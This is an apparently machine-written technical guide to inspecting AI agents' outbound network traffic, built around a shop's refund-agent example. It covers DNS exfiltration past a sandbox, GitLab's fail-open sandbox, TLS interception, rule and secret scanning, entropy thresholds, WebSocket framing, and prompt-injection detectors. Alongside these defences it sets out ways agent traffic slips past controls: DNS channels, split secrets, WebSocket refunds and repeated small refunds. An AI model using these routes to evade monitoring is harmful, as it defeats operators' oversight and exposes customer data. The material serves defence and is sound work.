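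In March 2026, security researchers reported that code running in the "Sandbox Mode" of an AWS Bedrock tool for running agents' programs could send data out through DNS lookups, even though the tool showed network access as off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* says that AWS reviewed the finding and said the behaviour was intended. AWS left the product unchanged and updated the documentation to state that the mode permits DNS lookups and limited outside access. A security specialist quoted in the article advises customers with sensitive data to switch to a mode that runs the tool in a private network they manage. Customers still have to restrict DNS lookups in that network.

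NVIDIA's team recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. That stops an agent from querying an attacker's server directly, but a trusted resolver may still forward the query there, so it also needs to refuse names that aren't on the allowlist. The setup is simpler when programs use a proxy explicitly. They give the proxy the hostname, and the proxy checks it against the allowlist before looking it up, so the agent's own environment needs no access to outside DNS.

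Waldrep's firewall rules block the agent's account from the internet but let it query the DNS resolver on the same machine to look up names. Unless that resolver filters what it forwards, the agent can send data out through it. An operator who follows his design should block these queries or add a filter to the resolver.

DNS can also help the proxy enforce its rules. Some protocols, including SSH, don't give the proxy the hostname a program is connecting to, so Docker's sandbox infers it from the program's earlier DNS lookup. If the program connects directly to an IP address, there is no lookup, and the operator has to write a rule for that address.

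### When the sandbox doesn't start

A restriction that works well can still fail to load. GitLab runs its agents' automated jobs inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which checks each network request against an allowlist. The runtime has to be present in the job's software image, and the machine has to allow it to create an isolated environment. If either condition isn't met, GitLab by default fails open, running the job without the sandbox. The job's log contains a warning, but none of the network rules apply, and the agent can contact anything the machine can.

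GitLab says this lets jobs continue to run even where the sandbox doesn't work. But an administrator could write a careful allowlist that gives no protection in some projects, and nobody would know without reading the logs.

A newer setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", makes the job stop with an error instead. An administrator can apply it to a whole GitLab installation, and the owner of a top-level group can apply it to every project in the group. Projects can't turn it off in their configuration files.

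The setting checks for a command named `srt`, which starts the sandbox. But a project that supplies its own software image or set-up script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation there. The set-up script also runs outside the sandbox, and according to GitLab's security guidance, it can get the access tokens of the user who started the job. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore affect what runs with another user's permissions.

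GitLab also advises customers to restrict outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a host firewall or a Kubernetes network policy. These controls apply even if the sandbox doesn't start, and a project's set-up script can't replace them by supplying a different `srt`.

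## Inspecting the content of HTTP and REST traffic

An allowlist can't stop an agent from posting a customer's home address on a site it is allowed to use. To catch that, the proxy has to read what the agent sends, but TLS encrypts nearly all web traffic.

### What a proxy can read

The table shows how much of the scripted refund request a proxy can read, depending on whether it decrypts the traffic.

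| Part of the exchange | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port (`api.payments.example`, 443) | Yes | Yes |
| Timing and number of bytes each way | Yes | Yes |
| Method and path (`POST /v1/refunds`) | No | Yes |
| Headers, including the shop's key | No | Yes |
| Body, including the order and amount | No | Yes |
| The payment company's reply | Size only | Yes |

Cloudflare's *Use TLS inspection* makes the same distinction for its own gateway. Without decryption, the gateway can apply rules based on the IP address, the domain and the user's identity. It needs decryption to act on the full path or to search the body for private data.

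Size and timing can still reveal a large data theft. The agent's requests to the courier's tracking site should be tiny, so the proxy should raise an alert on a 50-megabyte upload even if it can't read the contents. But one home address adds only a few dozen bytes to a request, too few to stand out.

*Gateway HTTP filtering and TLS decryption*, a personal blog post, mentions Encrypted ClientHello, a newer TLS feature that encrypts the server's name at the start of the exchange. This can hide even the host from a proxy that relies on redirected traffic, but a program configured to use the proxy still sends it the host name.

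### How TLS interception works

A client accepts a server's certificate only if an authority on its trusted list has signed it. TLS interception adds the proxy's own authority to that list. For the refund script, it works like this:

1. The operator creates a certificate authority (CA), which has a private signing key and a public certificate. The proxy keeps the key, and the operator adds the certificate to the trusted list in the agent's environment.
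2. The script requests a connection to `api.payments.example` through the proxy.
3. The proxy creates a certificate for that name, signs it with the CA's key and presents it to the script. The script accepts it and sets up an encrypted connection that ends at the proxy.
4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the payment company and checks the company's real certificate. The script can no longer do this itself, so if the proxy skipped the check, an impostor could take the payment company's place.
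5. The proxy decrypts the script's request, inspects it, encrypts it again and forwards it. The reply returns the same way.

Pipelock's *Configuration Reference*, the manual for an earlier version of Waldrep's open-source proxy, describes another check. The host named inside the decrypted request must match the host the program originally asked for. Without this check, a program could connect to a permitted host and then send requests to a forbidden one that shares its servers.

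### What interception costs

The operator has to install the certificate for every runtime the agent uses, because `curl`, Python, Node.js and Java don't all use the same list of trusted certificates. Coder's *TLS Interception* says that httpjail, a tool that filters a program's web requests, sets several environment variables to cover the common cases. A program that ignores these variables rejects the proxy's certificate, and its requests fail. An agent might then write a script that turns off certificate checking, which is a popular quick fix, but the script would accept a certificate from anyone. It's safer to install the certificate for each runtime when building the agent's environment, and to test each one.

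Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key. They refuse the proxy's certificate even when its CA is trusted, so the proxy has to block the connection or let it through unread. Pipelock also recommends letting traffic to model providers and package registries through unread, because interception can break large downloads and wastes processing time.

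The proxy doesn't scan the content of traffic covered by these exceptions. The npm registry, for example, accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so it could receive stolen data that the proxy never reads. Allowing access to package sites only during set-up, as described earlier, reduces this risk.

Interception also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because it can read customers' data as well as keys. An attacker who steals the CA's private key can impersonate any website to any program that trusts the CA.

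Products limit this damage to different degrees. httpjail never changes the computer's general list of trusted certificates, so a stolen key wouldn't affect the user's browser. Pipelock provides a command that adds its certificate to that list, though an operator can instead export the certificate and install it by hand. According to microsandbox's *TLS interception*, the product uses one development CA for all sandboxes on a machine by default, but operators can supply their own.

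Cloudflare notes that organizations often hesitate to inspect encrypted traffic. A proxy that intercepts everything on an employee's computer can read the employee's banking and medical pages. Customers' data raises a separate problem, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data and limits how long a company may keep it. These rules also cover copies in the proxy's logs.

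A company can reduce both problems by decrypting less traffic. The product documented in *Network scripting* intercepts only connections that match an operator's scripts. The shop could decrypt traffic to the payment company and to sites where the agent can post text, and leave the rest encrypted.

### Forward proxies and fetch proxies

The proxy in the refund example is a forward proxy, which relays requests that other programs make. A fetch proxy instead takes an address from the agent, downloads the page, extracts the text, scans it and returns what is left.

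Pipelock offers both modes. In fetch mode, the proxy itself makes the encrypted connection to the website, so no interception is needed. The agent's environment doesn't need a special certificate for the website, and a program's certificate pinning doesn't interfere. If the proxy extracts only visible text, it also removes instructions hidden in a page's description, one of the places Lan and colleagues tested. It would not remove instructions in the visible text.

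A fetch proxy is suitable only for reading pages. It can't send the refund POST, which needs its own headers and body, or handle all the requests that package managers and Git make. The agent's web tool has to be written to use a fetch proxy, but many programs can use a forward proxy once the operator sets `HTTPS_PROXY`. The shop could use a fetch proxy for its web-fetch tool and a forward proxy for everything else. Both need the network restrictions described earlier, and a fetch proxy still has to check each URL for private data before requesting it.

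### A REST rule for the $500 refund

A proxy that can read the refund request can enforce the $50 limit. *Claw Patrol* presents an open-source gateway that Deno, a software company, built for its own operations agents. The gateway decrypts traffic and can match a request's method, path and body. Deno describes it as early-stage (alpha) software.

Deno's *Rules* gives the syntax and even uses a refunds path as an example. The shop could write these rules:

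```hcl
rule "small-refunds" {
  endpoint  = http.payments
  priority  = 10
  condition = "http.method == 'POST' && http.path == '/v1/refunds' && http.body_json.amount_usd <= 50.0"
  verdict   = "allow"
}

rule "other-refunds" {
  endpoint  = http.payments
  condition = "http.method == 'POST' && http.path == '/v1/refunds'"
  approve   = [human_approver.refund-manager]
}

rule "everything-else" {
  endpoint = http.payments
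  priority = -100
  verdict  = "deny"
}
```

The gateway checks the rules from highest to lowest priority and applies the first one that matches. The script's $500 request is too large for the first rule but matches the second, so the gateway holds it for a manager. The last rule is necessary because Claw Patrol allows any request that no rule matches. The shop would need one more rule to permit the reporting scripts' GET requests.

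A single rule that holds refunds above $50 would be shorter, but if a request gave the amount under another name, the rule wouldn't match and the gateway would let the refund through. The rules above send that request to the manager. Claw Patrol also refuses a request if a rule depends on its body and the body is too large to read in full.

The gateway and the payment company also have to interpret the body the same way. If a body gives the amount twice, the gateway might check one figure while the payment company uses the other. The gateway should refuse ambiguous bodies. Pipelock blocks malformed form data for the same reason.

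Deno recommends giving the approver 90 seconds to respond and setting the calling program to time out after 240 seconds. If nobody responds in time, or the program times out first, the gateway doesn't forward the request. A shop manager who is busy with a customer could easily miss the 90-second deadline, so the shop might prefer a longer one.

These rules also check each request separately, so an agent could make ten refunds of $50 without approval. The MCP filter's $50 rule has the same weakness. To fix it, the shop needs a running total for each order, and its order system is probably the best place to keep one.

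### Searching a request for secrets

The refund rule works because the shop knows which field contains the amount. In a forum post or a support ticket, a secret could be anywhere, so a data-loss prevention (DLP) scanner has to search the whole request.

Before scanning a request, Pipelock extracts every text value from a JSON body and every text field from a form. If it doesn't recognise the format, it scans the raw text, so a program can't avoid the scan by mislabelling the body's format.

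Patterns can't match text inside compressed data, so a scanner has to decompress it first. It also has to limit the size of the output, because a small compressed file can expand enough to exhaust the scanner's memory. Pipelock instead blocks compressed bodies, which also stops legitimate programs that compress their uploads.

The scanner then decodes the text. Programs often put a file inside a JSON message by encoding it in base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OPSWAT's *How do I setup base64 content scanning for unknown requests and responses?* shows how an operator can specify which JSON field contains such a file, so that the scanner decodes it before checking it. Pipelock can decode several formats, including base64 and hexadecimal, according to Help Net Security.

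Next, the scanner looks for known kinds of credentials, many of which start with a recognisable prefix, such as `github_pat_` for one type of GitHub token. Pipelock's developer reports 46 built-in credential patterns in the configuration reference, 48 for version 2.3.0, and 65 in the description of version 3.7.0 on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. These counts don't measure how often the scanner finds credentials. If no built-in pattern covers the payment company's keys, the shop has to write its own.

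Pipelock can also search traffic for the values of its environment variables, including their base64, hexadecimal and base32 encodings. This can catch a key with no recognisable format, but only if the proxy has a copy of the key. That requirement weakens the design described earlier, in which the agent has the secrets and the proxy doesn't.

Some matches need a second check because ordinary numbers can resemble private ones, such as a 16-digit order number that looks like a payment card number. Card numbers must pass the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds the results to the other digits. The total must be divisible by 10. About one in ten random numbers passes, which fits Pipelock's claim that the check removes roughly 90% of false alarms. A stricter check for international bank account numbers removes about 99%.

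Pipelock runs the pattern search on a web address before it looks up the hostname, so that a secret in the hostname can't leak through the DNS query.

### Measuring randomness

A key without a recognisable format may still look random. Scanners often measure this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here, *p* is the fraction of the string made up of a given character, and the sum covers each different character. The result, in bits per character, is 0 for a string of identical characters and log₂ 16, or 4, for a string of 16 different characters.

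Lan and colleagues' entropy filter blocked values longer than 10 characters that scored above 4.0. Their sample key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore each appear three times, and 14 other characters appear once. Its entropy is:

H = 14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂ (20/3)

H ≈ 3.03 + 0.82 = 3.85

The key scores below 4.0, so the filter as described would let it through. The keyword filter could catch the key, but only because it contains the words "secret" and "api_key", and most real keys contain no such labels.

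The highest possible score for a string of *n* characters is log₂ *n*, so no string under 17 characters can exceed 4.0, no matter how random it is. The filter's stated minimum of 11 characters is misleading, because values of 11 to 16 characters can never trigger it. A hexadecimal key in consistent upper or lower case can't exceed 4.0 at any length, because it uses at most 16 different characters.

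Pipelock's default threshold is 4.5, which only strings of at least 23 characters can exceed. The developer chose it so that ordinary identifiers, such as the hexadecimal codes Git gives to saved changes, don't cause alarms. Pipelock's strict setting uses 3.5, but normal English text scores 3.5 to 4.0 according to the manual, so a threshold low enough to catch the sample key would also flag some ordinary text.

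Entropy is even less useful for finding customer data. The invented address "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" scores about 3.54, which is typical of English text.

### Budgets, decisions and logs

Data budgets limit how much an agent can send to each destination in a given time. Pipelock's reference lists default limits of 60 requests a minute to each domain and 2,048 characters per URL, which together allow almost 123,000 characters a minute in URLs alone. A separate limit on bytes per minute is off by default. These budgets can slow the theft of a whole customer database, but one customer's address would easily fit within them.

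Pipelock also has an optional budget for the total entropy of what an agent sends, partly to catch data split across several requests. The default of 4,096 bits in five minutes allows roughly 500 characters of random data. But one message to a model provider can contain over 100,000 bits, because it includes the whole conversation. Pipelock therefore recommends a budget of at least 500,000 bits when interception is on, which allows about 60,000 random characters by the same estimate. It also recommends exempting the model provider from the count.

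After these checks, the proxy can forward the request, block it, log a warning or replace the secret with a placeholder. Legitimate requests contain keys too, so finding one isn't enough reason to block a request. For example, the shop's refund server has to send its payment key to the payment company. Pipelock 3.7.0 exempts some providers' keys when they are sent to the provider that issued them.

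The default settings can leave much of this pipeline unused. In the reference, TLS interception and body scanning are off by default. With those settings, Pipelock could inspect the refund script's destination but not the key or the amount. If an operator turns body scanning on, a match triggers only a warning by default. Header scanning is listed as on by default, but omitting the setting from the configuration file turns it off.

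The log should record the destination, the decision and the rule that caused it, but not the secret itself. When Pipelock 3.7.0 replaces secrets with placeholders, its signed records count the secrets of each type without including their values. The person who runs Pipelock holds the signing key, so the signature doesn't prove that this person is honest.

### Why the destination still matters

Whether a request should be allowed can depend on its destination as well as its content. The shop may need to send a customer's address to the courier to arrange a delivery, but shouldn't send it to a forum. A content scanner that ignored the destination would have to allow both requests or block both.

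In *What is an agent firewall?*, Pipelock's developer, who writes as LPW, acknowledges that pattern matching misses new credential formats, encrypted data and information hidden inside other files. He argues that it still catches most real leaks because they involve well-known key formats. He gives no figures, and while this may be true of keys, matching key formats doesn't help with addresses or order histories.

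The project's table of attacks supports the case for destination rules. In the default "balanced" mode, Pipelock only logs encrypted data in a URL, and only if the entropy check detects it. In "strict" mode, which uses an allowlist, it blocks the request. Data can still leave through an allowlisted site, so the developer's claim that strict mode leaves "no exfiltration channel through the proxy itself" is too strong.

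*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on agents that run on scientific supercomputers, argues that traditional DLP wasn't designed for a hijacked agent that sends data through a legitimate encrypted service. Its proposed system, AEGIS, checks whether the agent should have read the data or contacted the network at all. AEGIS is meant to complement DLP, and the two address different failures. For example, an agent might have a good reason to read an order and post in a support forum, but include the customer's address by mistake.

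Good measurements of how often DLP scanners catch secrets in agent traffic are scarce. Lan and colleagues tested two content filters on an agent, but their results were inconsistent. *SecretSifter* (2026) tested secret detection on live web traffic from one organization's applications, not on agent traffic. Its author developed the tool and designed several of its detection categories with prior knowledge of that organization's credentials. The author warns that the results don't show how the tool would perform elsewhere. Outsiders can't repeat the main test because the data contains real credentials.

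The shop should therefore start with a short list of destinations and use content scanning as a second check on the sites it permits.

### Scanning replies for injected instructions

An intercepting proxy can also check responses. If it removes a planted instruction from a web page before the agent reads the page, the model cannot follow that instruction.

Pipelock first undoes common ways of disguising text, such as invisible characters and letters that only look like normal ones. It then searches for phrases typical of prompt injection, using 34 patterns in version 3.7.0 by the developer's count. If it finds a match, the proxy can block the page, remove the matching text, log a warning or ask a person what to do.

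Phrase matching causes false alarms because harmless pages can contain the phrases being matched. One published pattern matches "from now on you must", which could easily appear in a manufacturer's safety notice. The reference also includes steps for suppressing an alarm caused by `robots.txt`, a file that lists pages web crawlers should avoid.

Phrase matching also misses attacks that avoid those phrases. In Rahman and Kim's results, described earlier, attacks that resembled routine data handling worked much more often than plainly worded ones, which gives attackers good reason to avoid the obvious phrases. LPW argues that most real attacks use well-known wording because it works reliably, but these results suggest otherwise.

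Other detectors use a trained model to judge whether text contains injected instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that such detectors had false alarm rates from 0% to over 90% on harmless tool results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table gives the results for three detectors.

| Detector | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results flagged |
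|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The share of tasks stopped can be much higher than the share of results flagged because one task may involve several results. If ProtectAI v2's errors were independent, a task with three results would have about a 66% chance of at least one false alarm.

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a test on those would have made it look safe to use. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark was a much better guide to its rate on the other. The shop should test a detector on its own order records and API replies before letting it block anything. It also needs to test the detector on attacks, since a detector that never flags anything would have no false alarms.

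Detectors also struggle with real web pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an attack version and a harmless one, based mainly on injections found on live websites. Even strong detectors flagged many harmless pages. The detectors' accuracy depended on which view of the page they received, so a result from one browser tool may not apply to another.

Technical documentation often triggers false alarms because it is full of instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its combined defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, and that most of the flagged texts contained instruction-like language. At that rate, 1,000 harmless pages would produce about 57 false alarms.

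The agent needs a separate scanner even if its own model is good at spotting attacks. *BrowseSafe++* found that models sometimes followed injected instructions during a task despite correctly identifying them when asked. The proxy therefore has to withhold the flagged text. The support agent can usually answer a question about a kettle without a forum page, but if the proxy blocks the payment company's reply, the agent may miss the confirmation of a refund and try to issue it again.

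## Inspecting WebSocket and other long-lived connections

A proxy that reads HTTP requests can hold the shop's scripted refund because the amount is in the request body. If the payment company also accepted refunds over a WebSocket, the script could open one connection and send any number of refund messages through it. Those messages aren't HTTP requests, so rules about methods, paths and bodies wouldn't apply to them.

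### From a web request to an open channel

Under the standard by Fette and Melnikov, the client starts with a GET request that asks to change protocols. For the payment company, it might look like this:

```http
GET /v1/refunds/live HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Upgrade: websocket
Connection: Upgrade
Sec-WebSocket-Key: dGhlIHNhbXBsZSBub25jZQ==
Sec-WebSocket-Version: 13
Authorization: Bearer SHOP_KEY
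```

The server agrees with status 101:

```http
HTTP/1.1 101 Switching Protocols
Upgrade: websocket
Connection: Upgrade
Sec-WebSocket-Accept: s3pPLMBiTxaQ9kYGzzhZRbK+xOo=
```

The server combines the value in `Sec-WebSocket-Key` with a fixed string, hashes the result and returns the hash. This proves that the server understood the request, but the value doesn't encrypt anything.

Once a WebSocket connection is open, either side can send a message at any time, and the messages have no HTTP method, path or headers. The shop's key appears only in the opening request and typically authorizes everything the script sends afterwards. A proxy that checks only the opening request therefore lets through all the refunds that follow.

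Rules about HTTP methods can make this worse, because a WebSocket connection opens with a GET request. One rule allows the shop's reporting scripts to send GET requests to `/v1/refunds` and anything below it, so it would also let them open this connection and request refunds. The proxy should refuse any request to switch to WebSocket unless a rule permits it for that host and path.

Most WebSocket connections use TLS, which encrypts the opening request too, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't tell a WebSocket from an ordinary web connection.

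### Products that stop at the opening request

Several established security products don't read WebSocket messages, according to their makers' documentation, which may be out of date. Cloudflare's *WebSocket traffic* states that the company's gateway logs the opening HTTP details but doesn't inspect or log what follows. Customers can filter these connections with a rule that matches the 101 response. Broadcom's support article *Detection for WebSocket connections* reports that the company's DLP product doesn't detect content sent this way and lists support for this as an enhancement request.

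Forcepoint's *Auto tunneling of WebSocket Traffic* describes an option to let WebSocket traffic through uninspected while still inspecting the same application's ordinary web requests. This is better than exempting the whole application from decryption, but the shop's $50 rule would still miss refunds sent over the WebSocket.

Other products can read the messages if the customer configures them to. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Non-File Based Traffic*, an administrator has to enable DLP for non-file traffic and then enable WebSocket inspection. Zuplo's *WebSocket Pipeline Handler* describes a proxy that can run each message through policies that inspect, change or drop it. Since these products can inspect WebSocket traffic, Waldrep exaggerates in *Every protocol your agent speaks, scanned* by calling WebSocket the protocol "nobody's been watching". A buyer still needs to check whether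 a product has this feature and whether it is on by default.

### Frames, masking and compression

A WebSocket message is sent as one or more frames. Each frame has a short header that gives the type and length of its contents and shows whether it is the last frame of the message. One example in the WebSocket standard sends "Hello" as two frames, "Hel" and "lo". A scanner that searched each frame separately would miss "Hello", and would also miss an API key split this way.

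Control frames can arrive between the parts of a message. They include pings, which check that the other side still responds, and close frames, which end the connection. Each can carry up to 125 bytes of data, enough for a customer's address. The proxy should search this data too, or answer pings itself instead of forwarding them.

Clients also mask every frame they send. The client picks four random bytes as a masking key, puts them in the frame and combines them with the contents by exclusive or (XOR), an operation that restores the original when repeated. In the standard's example, the masking key is `37 fa 21 3d` in hexadecimal:

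| | H | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original byte | 48 | 65 | 6c | 6c | 6f |
| Masking key, repeated | 37 | fa | 21 | 3d | 37 |
| Byte sent | 7f | 9f | 4d | 51 | 58 |

WebSocket masking is meant to protect older proxies. Researchers had shown that a web page could send WebSocket data that looked like an HTTP request, causing some proxies to store a false copy of another site's file. Masking uses a fresh random key for each frame, so the page can't choose which bytes appear on the network. It isn't encryption, because anyone who can read the frame can also read the key.

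WebSocket compression is optional. *Compression Extensions for WebSocket* (Yoshino, 2015) defines a method that the client offers and the server accepts in the opening handshake. One bit in a message's first frame shows whether the message is compressed. The sender compresses the whole message before dividing it into frames, so the receiver has to join the frames before decompressing them.

The compressor can also refer back to as much as 32,768 bytes of earlier messages. If the proxy skips one message to save time, it may be unable to decompress the next. The client and server can agree to compress each message independently, but a proxy can avoid the problem altogether by removing the compression offer from the opening request. A server isn't allowed to use an extension that the client didn't offer, so both sides then send uncompressed messages, which puts more data on the network.

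### What the proxy does with each message

The order of the steps matters. Each frame has its own masking key, so the proxy has to unmask frames before joining them.

1. Check the destination, path and headers of the opening request, and search the headers for secrets, before contacting the server.
2. When the server replies with 101, note which extensions it accepted. If the proxy doesn't understand one of them, close the connection.
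3. Read each frame's header and compare the stated length with a limit before storing the contents.
4. Unmask frames from the client. Frames from the server are not masked.
5. Set control frames aside for separate checks and join the other frames into a message, with a limit on the total size.
6. Decompress the message if its first frame is marked as compressed, with a limit on the output.
7. Decode the contents, search for secrets or injected instructions, apply rules such as the $50 limit, and forward the message if it passes.

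The limit in step 3 protects against a single frame, which can have a declared length of billions of gigabytes. The limit in step 5 protects against an endless series of small frames that together could fill the proxy's memory.

If the proxy can't finish a check, it should fail closed. The WebSocket standard provides close code 1009 for a message that is too big and 1008 for one that violates a policy. It doesn't define how the other program should react, so an agent may reconnect and try again. The proxy should log each closure and limit repeated attempts.

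Messages marked as binary need their own rule. Pipelock's sample settings refuse them, which is a sensible default for a service that doesn't need them. The standard lets applications put ordinary text in binary messages, so Waldrep's explanation that they contain no text to scan doesn't always hold. Pipelock also can't read compressed traffic, which is a limit of the product, not the protocol. Programs have to connect through a Pipelock address that names the real destination, so an operator must reconfigure each program that uses WebSockets and block its direct connections.

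### Finding a secret that arrives in pieces

A proxy can hold a short refund message until all of it arrives. It can't do this for a stream with no clear end, and holding large messages uses a lot of memory. The proxy can instead search such data as it arrives, keeping the end of the previous text and searching it together with the new text.

Suppose the longest pattern is *L* bytes. A match that the proxy hasn't already found must include at least one new byte, so at most *L* − 1 of its bytes arrived earlier. Keeping the last *L* − 1 bytes is therefore enough. If the shop's key were the eight characters `SHOP_KEY`, the proxy would keep seven:

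| Piece received | Text searched | Last seven bytes, kept for the next search |
|---|---|---|
| `key=SHO` | `key=SHO` | `key=SHO` |
| `P_` | `key=SHOP_` | `y=SHOP_` |
| `KEY;` | `y=SHOP_KEY;` | Match found |

In the second row, a proxy that kept bytes from only the latest piece would be left with just `P_` and would miss the key. The proxy has to take the seven bytes from the combined text.

*L* must also cover encoded forms of the secret. A 40-byte key is 56 characters long in base64 and 80 in hexadecimal, so a search for all three forms needs an overlap of 79 bytes. Pipelock keeps 512 bytes, enough for patterns of up to 513 bytes.

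The table gives the maximum memory for 1,000 connections, counting both directions. The last row uses the 1 MiB message limit in Pipelock's sample settings.

| What the proxy keeps | Per direction | 1,000 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 512 bytes | About 1 MB |
| Earlier text for decompression | 32,768 bytes | About 66 MB |
| Whole messages | 1,048,576 bytes | About 2.1 GB |

The overlap adds little overhead, but the proxy can still send part of a secret before finding it. If the proxy in the example forwarded each piece after searching it, it would already have sent `key=SHOP_` by the time it found the match. Closing the connection would hold back only the last three characters. If the secret were a customer's address, the part already sent might be all a thief needed.

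To prevent this, the proxy can delay the last *L* − 1 bytes until it has searched them with the next piece. It has to release them at the end of a message, or the recipient would wait for text that may never come. It can't apply the $50 rule this way, because it needs the complete amount before it forwards any part of the refund request. The shop's refund messages are a few hundred bytes long, so a 16 KB limit would be ample, and it would keep the memory for 1,000 connections to about 33 MB.

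Waldrep also recommends overlapping the scans of consecutive messages, in case a program splits a secret across them. This works only if the two parts are next to each other in the raw text. If each part is in its own JSON message, brackets and field names separate them. A proxy could extract the values before joining them, but a fixed overlap will still miss parts sent far apart. The shop's list of permitted destinations doesn't have this weakness.

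### Server-sent events and streamed replies

Server-sent events are simpler to inspect because, as *WebSocket Protocol Deep Dive into the RFC* notes, they travel in only one direction. The client sends an ordinary HTTP request, and the server keeps its response open and adds events to it. To send anything else, the client must make a new request with its own method, path and body, so the REST rules for outgoing data still work.

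Model providers often stream replies this way so users can start reading before the model finishes. Orq.ai's *Invoke an agent*, for example, offers a choice between one complete response and a stream of events. Each event may hold only a few characters inside a JSON wrapper, so a scanner has to extract the text from every event and join it before searching. Overlapping the raw bytes would leave the wrappers in the text being searched.

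A proxy that holds the whole reply can block it before any of it reaches the user, but the user loses the benefit of streaming. For a chat answer, a reasonable compromise is to delay the text briefly and scan it in overlapping segments. A tool call's arguments are of little use until they are complete, so the proxy can hold back a streamed tool call until it has checked all of it, without delaying the text around it.

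### HTTP/2, HTTP/3 and gRPC

HTTP/2 mixes several requests and replies on one connection in a binary format, so the proxy has to separate them before applying its rules. A WebSocket on HTTP/2 opens with a CONNECT request and status 200, so a rule that looks for an `Upgrade` header or status 101 would miss it.

HTTP/3 runs over UDP, so traffic may never reach a proxy built for TCP. Broadcom's *WSS proxy not sending facebook.com traffic to DLP cloud* (WSS is the proxy service) describes a case where browser traffic went straight from the customer's network to the site because the "Allow HTTP/3" setting was on. The DLP service didn't check the traffic, and it didn't appear in the proxy's reports. Broadcom's fix was to turn the setting off. According to Cloudflare's *HTTP policies*, its gateway can inspect HTTP/3 if the customer turns on the UDP proxy.

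gRPC, a system for calling functions on another machine, runs over HTTP/2 and can stream messages in both directions within one request. Its usual message format identifies fields by number instead of by name. A proxy could still find a key in the text, but it would need the payment company's schema to know which number is the refund amount.

An operator whose proxy reads only HTTP/1.1 can block UDP, as described earlier, and configure the proxy to offer clients only that version. This breaks gRPC programs, so the operator would have to inspect them another way or do without them.

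### Which agents use WebSockets

OpenAI's Codex is the clearest documented case of an agent moving to WebSockets. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that Codex, which reaches the model through the Responses API, moved most of that traffic to WebSockets, though they give no exact share. Codex made the change for speed, because it no longer has to resend the whole conversation after every tool call. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* reports a speed gain of up to roughly 40% for jobs with 20 or more tool calls.

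According to the same guide, a connection can last 60 minutes, and removing a host from the allowlist does not affect connections that are already open unless the proxy closes them. Each turn contains only new input, which reduces the amount to scan, but the proxy has to assemble the turns if it is to inspect the whole conversation. One connection can also carry up to 32 named conversations and one unnamed conversation, with their events mixed together. The proxy should keep a separate overlap for each conversation, or it will join text from unrelated ones.

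OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists WebSockets as an experimental way for other programs to control Codex, with one JSON-RPC message in each text frame. The server can also accept WebSocket connections over a Unix socket, which a network proxy can't inspect. OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket* and Cartesia's *WebSocket* both describe voice agent connections that mix audio with control events. A text scanner can't search the audio without first transcribing it.

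An operator can block WebSockets where nothing needs them. Netskope's *Block WebSocket WSS Traffic* recommends testing a company-wide block on a few users for several weeks first, because some business applications use WebSockets without the customer knowing. Codex can work without them. According to *WebSocket Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), a personal blog post, recent versions use WebSockets automatically with the built-in OpenAI provider, but operators have to turn them on for a custom provider.

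No published study appears to measure how much agent traffic uses WebSockets. Yu and Nathan's "majority" covers only the connection between one company's agent and its model, not the WebSockets that agents' scripts or tools open to other services. The shop can count its own agents' WebSocket connections by having the proxy log every request to switch protocols, if the proxy decrypts the traffic.

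## Combining egress inspection with tool-call scanning

A proxy that decrypts web requests and WebSocket messages can read a request for a $500 refund whichever program sends it, but it can't check whether a manager approved the refund. A tool-call scanner can look up the approval but can't read the request that reaches the payment company. The table compares the information available to each.

| Information | Tool-call scanning | Egress inspection |
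|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | Yes | No |
| Agent or user that made the call | Yes, from its token | No, only the container or account that sent the request |
| Manager's approval | Yes, if the shop records it | No |
| Program that opened the connection | No | Its container or account (the exact process needs a record from the operating system) |
| Destination | No | Yes |
| Bytes sent and received | No | Yes |
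| Request the outside service received | No | Yes, with decryption |

Many decisions need only one of these layers, such as when the scanner hides a forbidden tool or the proxy blocks an unlisted site. The shop needs both to decide whether an outgoing request carries out a call that somebody approved. If a manager approves a $50 refund and a faulty tool server sends the payment company a request for $500, the approval and the request each look valid, so the shop has to compare them to find the error.

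### The parts of GitHub's system

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in GitHub's automation service, has both layers. An agent there might read new bug reports and propose fixes. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes these components:

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Agent container | Runs the agent and every command it starts |
| Squid, an egress proxy | Compares outgoing web traffic with a list of permitted domains |
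| MCP gateway | Starts tool servers in their own containers, filters tool calls and forwards them |
| API proxy | Forwards the agent's requests to the model provider |
| Safe outputs | Stores the changes the agent wants to make and carries them out after it exits |

The API proxy holds the model key and the gateway holds the tool servers' keys, so the agent container needs neither. Firewall rules send the container's web traffic to Squid, and the set-up program drops its permission to change those rules before it starts the agent. These rules cover more than the firewall of GitHub's Copilot agent, which applies only to shell commands.

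### A tool call, a page fetch and a model call

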